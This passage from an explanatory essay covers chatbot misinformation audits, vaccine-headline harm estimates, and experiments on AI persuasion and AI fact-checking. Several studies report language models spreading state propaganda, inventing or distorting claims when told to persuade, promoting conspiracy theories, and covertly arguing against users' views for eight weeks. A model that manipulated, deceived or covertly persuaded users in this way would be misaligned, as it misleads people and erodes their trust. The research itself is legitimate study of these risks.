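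This tactic works best in a "data void", a subject with little reliable information. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish fighter pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. The Danish military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. By contrast, news outlets had reported extensively on the massacre in Bucha, and every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

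Blocking the Pravda websites isn't enough to stop chatbots from repeating their stories. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing the sites but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites. Chatbots also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, languages in which Sadeghi says fact-checking is less robust and state-affiliated content is common.

A data void can also exist for a few days after an event, before anyone has published a correction. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own fact-checks of them. In five months it found 39 major errors, many about fake or mislabelled images. Several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, then gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article. In other cases, models kept repeating the error.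 Full Fact didn't report an error rate, so its count can't be compared with NewsGuard's 28%.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that, when it retested the same claims on its website, the answers debunked them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when corrections were already online, so the results don't show what users would have seen on the first day.

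### Asking the same question every day

For its separate benchmark, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the organisation asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff judged the answers by five criteria:

- Factuality: are the claims accurate, and do they represent the evidence correctly?
- Transparency: does the chatbot cite good sources and admit uncertainty?
- Timeliness: is the information current?
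- Consistency: does the chatbot give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- Civic responsibility: is the answer balanced, does it avoid amplifying misinformation, and does it help people take part in public life?

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Asking every day also reveals errors that a single test could miss, since a chatbot may give the wrong answer on Sunday and the right one on Monday.

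The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services and compared the answers with the government's website. Most answers were accurate, but some were seriously wrong. For example, one model wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The institute also criticised long answers, which can overwhelm people with unrelated information. But when it made the models answer more briefly, they became less accurate.

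### What each audit counts

The table shows what the five main audits of news and civic information measured. A dash means the published results have no separate score for that problem. Full Fact didn't combine its findings into one failure rate, so its row mostly lists the relevant criteria.

| Audit | Factual error | Poor sourcing | Missing context | Bias | Repeating a known falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
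| EBU and BBC, 2025 | A fifth (major problems) | A third (serious problems) | Judged, but included in the overall figure | Judged whether answers separated opinion from fact | – |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | – | – | – | – | More than 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, all topics | About 30% | 15% cited foreign state-controlled media | – | Almost a quarter | – |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | – | Compared with search engines, but not a failure | – | – | About a quarter, including muddled answers |
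| Full Fact, 2026 | Factuality, timeliness | Transparency | Found in answers about rules that vary within the UK | Civic responsibility | Civic responsibility |
| What the column concerns | Truth | Truth and effects on the public | Truth and effects on the public | Mostly effects on the public | Truth, but expected effects influence which falsehoods auditors choose |

Factual error is the only column that concerns truth alone. An auditor can check a date or a premium against the records without considering who will read the answer. The last column also depends on whether a claim is false, but auditors choose which falsehoods to test, and that choice affects what the test measures. NPR and NewsGuard chose state propaganda because people worry about its influence.

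Poor sourcing can mean two different things. One is citing an article that doesn't support the answer, which anyone can check by reading the article. Research cited by NPR found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had this problem or lacked a citation. The other is citing a source that the tester objects to. Forum AI objected when Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, in an answer about what form of government the United States has. Such an answer could be correct, but calling it a failure makes sense if the citation leads people to trust the newspaper on other subjects, which is a prediction about the public.

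Missing context can make an answer false, as when a chatbot presents a rule for England as a rule for the whole UK. In other cases, an auditor has to decide what readers need to know and what they would wrongly conclude without it. Judging bias depends even more on a view of what chatbots should do, because an answer can favour one party through its choice of facts even when every fact is accurate. Full Fact makes this concern explicit in its criterion of civic responsibility, which is whether an answer supports informed participation.

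The auditors also have their own interests. NewsGuard offers AI developers FAILSafe, a product with information about false claims and the websites that spread them, so it benefits if developers worry about false claims. Forum AI calls its judging technology proprietary and wants AI companies to trust its assessments. Full Fact makes AI tools for fact-checkers, and the EBU's members publish the news that chatbots summarise. Google's researchers built SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS tests, and Gemini models came first in both at launch.

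These interests don't make the results wrong. NPR judged the answers itself, and its failure rate of about a quarter was close to NewsGuard's 28%. But NPR used falsehoods and fact-checks from NewsGuard, so the two results aren't fully independent. Outsiders can check an audit most easily when the auditor publishes the questions, the reference answers and a separate rate for factual errors. Someone who disagrees with Forum AI about which newspapers a chatbot should cite can then set aside the 90% and still use the 36%.

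## Does falsehood predict harm, and do verdicts reduce it?

People who start by asking whether a claim is true and people who start by asking whether it is harmful disagree most about how well falsity predicts harm. If false claims cause most of the harm, a platform can address most of the problem by finding and labeling them, but otherwise it could label every falsehood correctly and still miss most of the harm.

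### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. They argue that content can change behaviour on a large scale only if it persuades people and many people see it:

total effect = number of views × average effect per view

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments that measured the effect per view. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They said before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot between items, and being false wasn't enough to make an item persuasive.

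The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. Other participants rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was good or bad for people's health. Only the health rating consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how harmful each headline made the vaccine look. Whether a headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference either.

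Allen, Watts and Rand used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Facebook's data showed how many people had seen each link. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links had 2.7 billion views in total, and those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 0.3% of the views.

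### Effect per view and total effect

That 0.3% was 8.7 million views. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so the average user saw flagged misinformation 0.037 times. At 1.5 points per view, the total effect is about 0.06 points per user (0.037 × 1.5). The researchers themselves estimated 0.05 points, according to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They estimated 2.28 points for unflagged stories that raised doubts about the vaccine, or 46 times as much.

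The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that US health officials were investigating why. The link had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined. The table compares the total effects of the story and the flagged misinformation under three assumptions about how persuasive the headline was.

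| | Views | Effect per view | Equivalent number of people who stop intending to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged misinformation | 8.7 million | 1.5 points | 130,500 |
| Doctor headline, if equally persuasive | 54.9 million | 1.5 points | 823,500 |
| Doctor headline, if half as persuasive | 54.9 million | 0.75 points | 411,750 |
| Doctor headline, if a tenth as persuasive | 54.9 million | 0.15 points | 82,350 |

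The doctor headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged misinformation if each view had been only 16% as persuasive as a view of a flagged post. Flagged posts lowered intentions more per view, so they were more dangerous to any one reader, but falsity can still matter very little for the total effect. A fact-checker who could check only ten stories a day would have had more reason to check the doctor headline.

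The 46-fold gap warrants caution. It compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, some of which may have contained unchecked falsehoods. The data also cover only links, not photos, videos or plain text posts. And the experiments measured intentions, which people don't always act on. The researchers estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated if Facebook users had seen neither kind of content. This implies that only a little over half of the roughly 5.4 million lost intentions (2.3% of 233 million) would have become vaccinations.

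Fact-checking may also have helped create the gap, because Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people. If those posts would otherwise have had ten times as many views, their total effect would have been about 0.56 points per user, and fact-checking would have prevented about 0.5 of those points. Even the full 0.56 points would be only a quarter of the effect of the unflagged stories.

A checker who cares only about truth could still have found a problem with the doctor headline by checking what readers concluded from it, as with the shop's sales figures. Many probably concluded that the vaccine had killed him, but the cause of death was uncertain according to the article, so the right verdict on that conclusion at the time was "not enough evidence". In Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely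 to give people a false impression, as well as whether it is false.

However, the study's measure of harm doesn't distinguish a misleading story from a justified warning. If a vaccine really were dangerous for people with a certain allergy, an accurate headline about it would also lower vaccination intentions. Someone who used the measure alone to decide what to remove would remove the warning too.

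### Chatbots that persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tests how falsehood relates to persuasion in conversations with AI. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

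The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automatic ones. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the automatic ratings may be less reliable for messages from other models. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

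Models were most persuasive when told to use plenty of facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction also lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% and raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25. If the number of claims went from 10 to 25, inaccurate claims would rise from about two to nine or ten. Changes in training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

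| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Choosing replies that another model predicts will be persuasive | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

### Did the false claims do the persuading?

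A model that makes more claims may be more persuasive because of the false ones, or because it makes more claims overall. The researchers found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. Instructing the model to invent information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points without a gain in persuasion. This was a weak test because, in conversations with 20 claims each, it would add only one false claim every two conversations.

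In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) changed the share of false claims much more. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. An automatic check found that about 91% of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

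| Model | Rise in belief after arguing for the theory | Fall in belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

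Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. This was partly because, in about 15% of conversations, it didn't follow its instructions to promote the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did try to promote the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as it was without the accuracy instruction. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even without that instruction and with permission to invent evidence, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

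The other results suggest that a chatbot doesn't need many false claims to mislead people. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Grok's, and Claude was at least as persuasive. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points, close to the average. Costello and colleagues explain that a model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or place true claims side by side to imply something false. Scoring each claim separately would miss this, as in the example of Ada Brandt's supposed disgrace.

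### From opinions to actions

Changing what people believe doesn't always change what they do. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, nobody published the posts. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. After a chatbot argued for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, whichever model was used. The chatbots persuaded people of false and true conclusions about equally well in private, but people were more reluctant to repeat the false ones in public.

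In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured real behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation about the cause raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

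The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. This may be partly because opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who did. People who already agree may need encouragement to act, which a chatbot can give without making any checkable claims.

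Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a persuasive chatbot, so the results measure only the effect per conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also looked at how often persuasion happens in ordinary use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

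The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first can't be distinguished from zero. Only 60% of the hidden persuasion group saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But low exposure explains only part of the gap, because a passing remark also persuades people much less than a full conversation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it was about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

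### Does a verdict help its reader?

People are bad at noticing on their own that an AI assistant is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an assistant. When they learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Reliable verdicts can therefore help people decide which sources to trust, as well as whether to believe a particular claim.

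An unreliable verdict may not help. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
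| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change it. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.06 points, almost entirely because participants believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it had little chance of producing the same benefit.

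Newer models do better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked headlines with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The researchers gave it either left-leaning or right-leaning instructions and sources, but both versions labelled at least 80% of the headlines correctly. The table shows how participants' trust in a headline changed, on a five-point scale, in each of two studies.

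| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly labelled | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, labelled unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, correctly labelled | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, labelled unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. A checker that gave only "true" and "false" verdicts would therefore raise average trust in true headlines if it got more than about half of them right. GPT-5.1 easily met that standard, whereas the older ChatGPT labelled more true headlines false than true. The chatbot's political slant mattered little, and mainly for true headlines that went against a participant's politics, which gained less trust when the chatbot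 also seemed politically distant.

Renault and colleagues also found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalised chatbot replies moved further towards the truth than a control group. But a fluent explanation can also make people careless. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers against a document. People checked answers faster with relevant passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also fast with an AI explanation, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

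### When warnings damage trust in accurate news

He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mistaken warning labels made people trust accurate stories less, which researchers call the "tainted truth effect". Their own results show how this could become a problem for a platform that displays only warnings. Suppose people see 1,000 headlines, 50 of which are false, and a checker labels 90% of each kind correctly and mislabels the rest. It would put warnings on 45 false headlines and 95 true ones. If each warning changed trust as much as in the first study, the warnings would remove a total of 35 points of trust from false headlines and 91 from true ones.

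If the platform also displayed "true" verdicts, 855 accurate headlines would gain an average of 0.93 points each, which would far outweigh the loss. Five false headlines would also gain trust, by about 0.45 points each. This is a reason to publish confirmations, which professional fact-checkers rarely publish and X's rules for Community Notes don't allow. A platform could also show a warning only when the checker is very confident, but it would then leave more falsehoods unlabelled. People may take an unlabelled false story to be true, which He and colleagues call the "implied truth effect".

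### How much harm has anyone shown?

Sceptics argue that, outside surveys, researchers have rarely shown that misinformation causes harm. Much of the evidence is correlational, such as a finding that people who share vaccine misinformation are less likely to get vaccinated. But they may share it because they already oppose vaccines. Experiments avoid this problem but mostly measure opinions or intentions just after participants see something they wouldn't have chosen to read.

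In the Scientific American article *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand describe two papers from the same issue of *Nature*. One called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think, while the other found that exposure to it was low and mostly limited to a small fringe of users. Allen and Rand agree with the sceptics that false stories from disreputable sites are rare and that studies show they have little effect on political behaviour. But they argue that such stories are only a small part of what misleads people, and that misleading headlines from respected newspapers and false statements by politicians reach far more people.

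Allen and Rand point out that one in five Americans refused a COVID-19 vaccine and that a mob attacked the US Capitol in the belief that the 2020 election had been stolen. These examples show that false beliefs are common and that some people act on them, but not that any particular content caused the beliefs. Allen and Rand accept that a broader definition makes researchers more vulnerable to accusations of bias. They suggest using experiments to test whether content misleads people, so that researchers don't have to rely on their own judgement.

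A study's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose half of a control group intends to get vaccinated, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change. They would need about 7,500 people in each group to detect the 2.28-point effect of unflagged stories, and about 16 million to detect the 0.05-point effect of flagged misinformation. No ordinary experiment could detect an average effect as small as the second one, even though it would amount to more than 100,000 people across Facebook's American users. However, a sceptic can fairly reply that an effect this small shouldn't be the main concern of public policy.

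The petition experiments weaken part of the sceptics' case, because they show that a short conversation can cause people to act. But signing a petition is easy and usually harmless. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could get someone to refuse a vaccine or attack a building, and researchers can't ethically test this. They could instead randomly choose which harmful falsehoods to correct, then compare what people do.

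### Results that would count for and against separation

The vaccine study supports judging truth separately from harm in one respect. Flagged misinformation was more persuasive per view than unflagged content but had a much smaller total effect, so a verdict on truth can't replace an estimate of harm, or the reverse. The result also counts against using falsity alone to decide which posts deserve attention, since a platform that ranked posts by how false they were would have put the microchip rumours above the doctor headline.

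The case for separation would be stronger if most harmful but literally true stories harmed people by giving readers false beliefs. Researchers could test this by asking people what they concluded from each headline and checking those conclusions against evidence. If headlines that led to false conclusions did most of the damage, a truth test that included readers' conclusions would find most of the harm. Even a perfect truth test would miss much of the harm if headlines that left readers correctly informed did just as much damage.

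To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could give two teams of fact-checkers the same budget and have one check the claims most likely to be false and the other check those with the highest forecast harm. Both teams would use the same standard of evidence. Researchers would randomly assign each region one team's work, then compare vaccination records. If the second team prevented more harm, that would support choosing claims by forecast harm, but it wouldn't justify letting harm affect the verdicts. Justifying that would take evidence that adjusting the standard of proof to the possible harm leads to better decisions than publishing the evidence and the checker's confidence and letting readers decide how much certainty they need.
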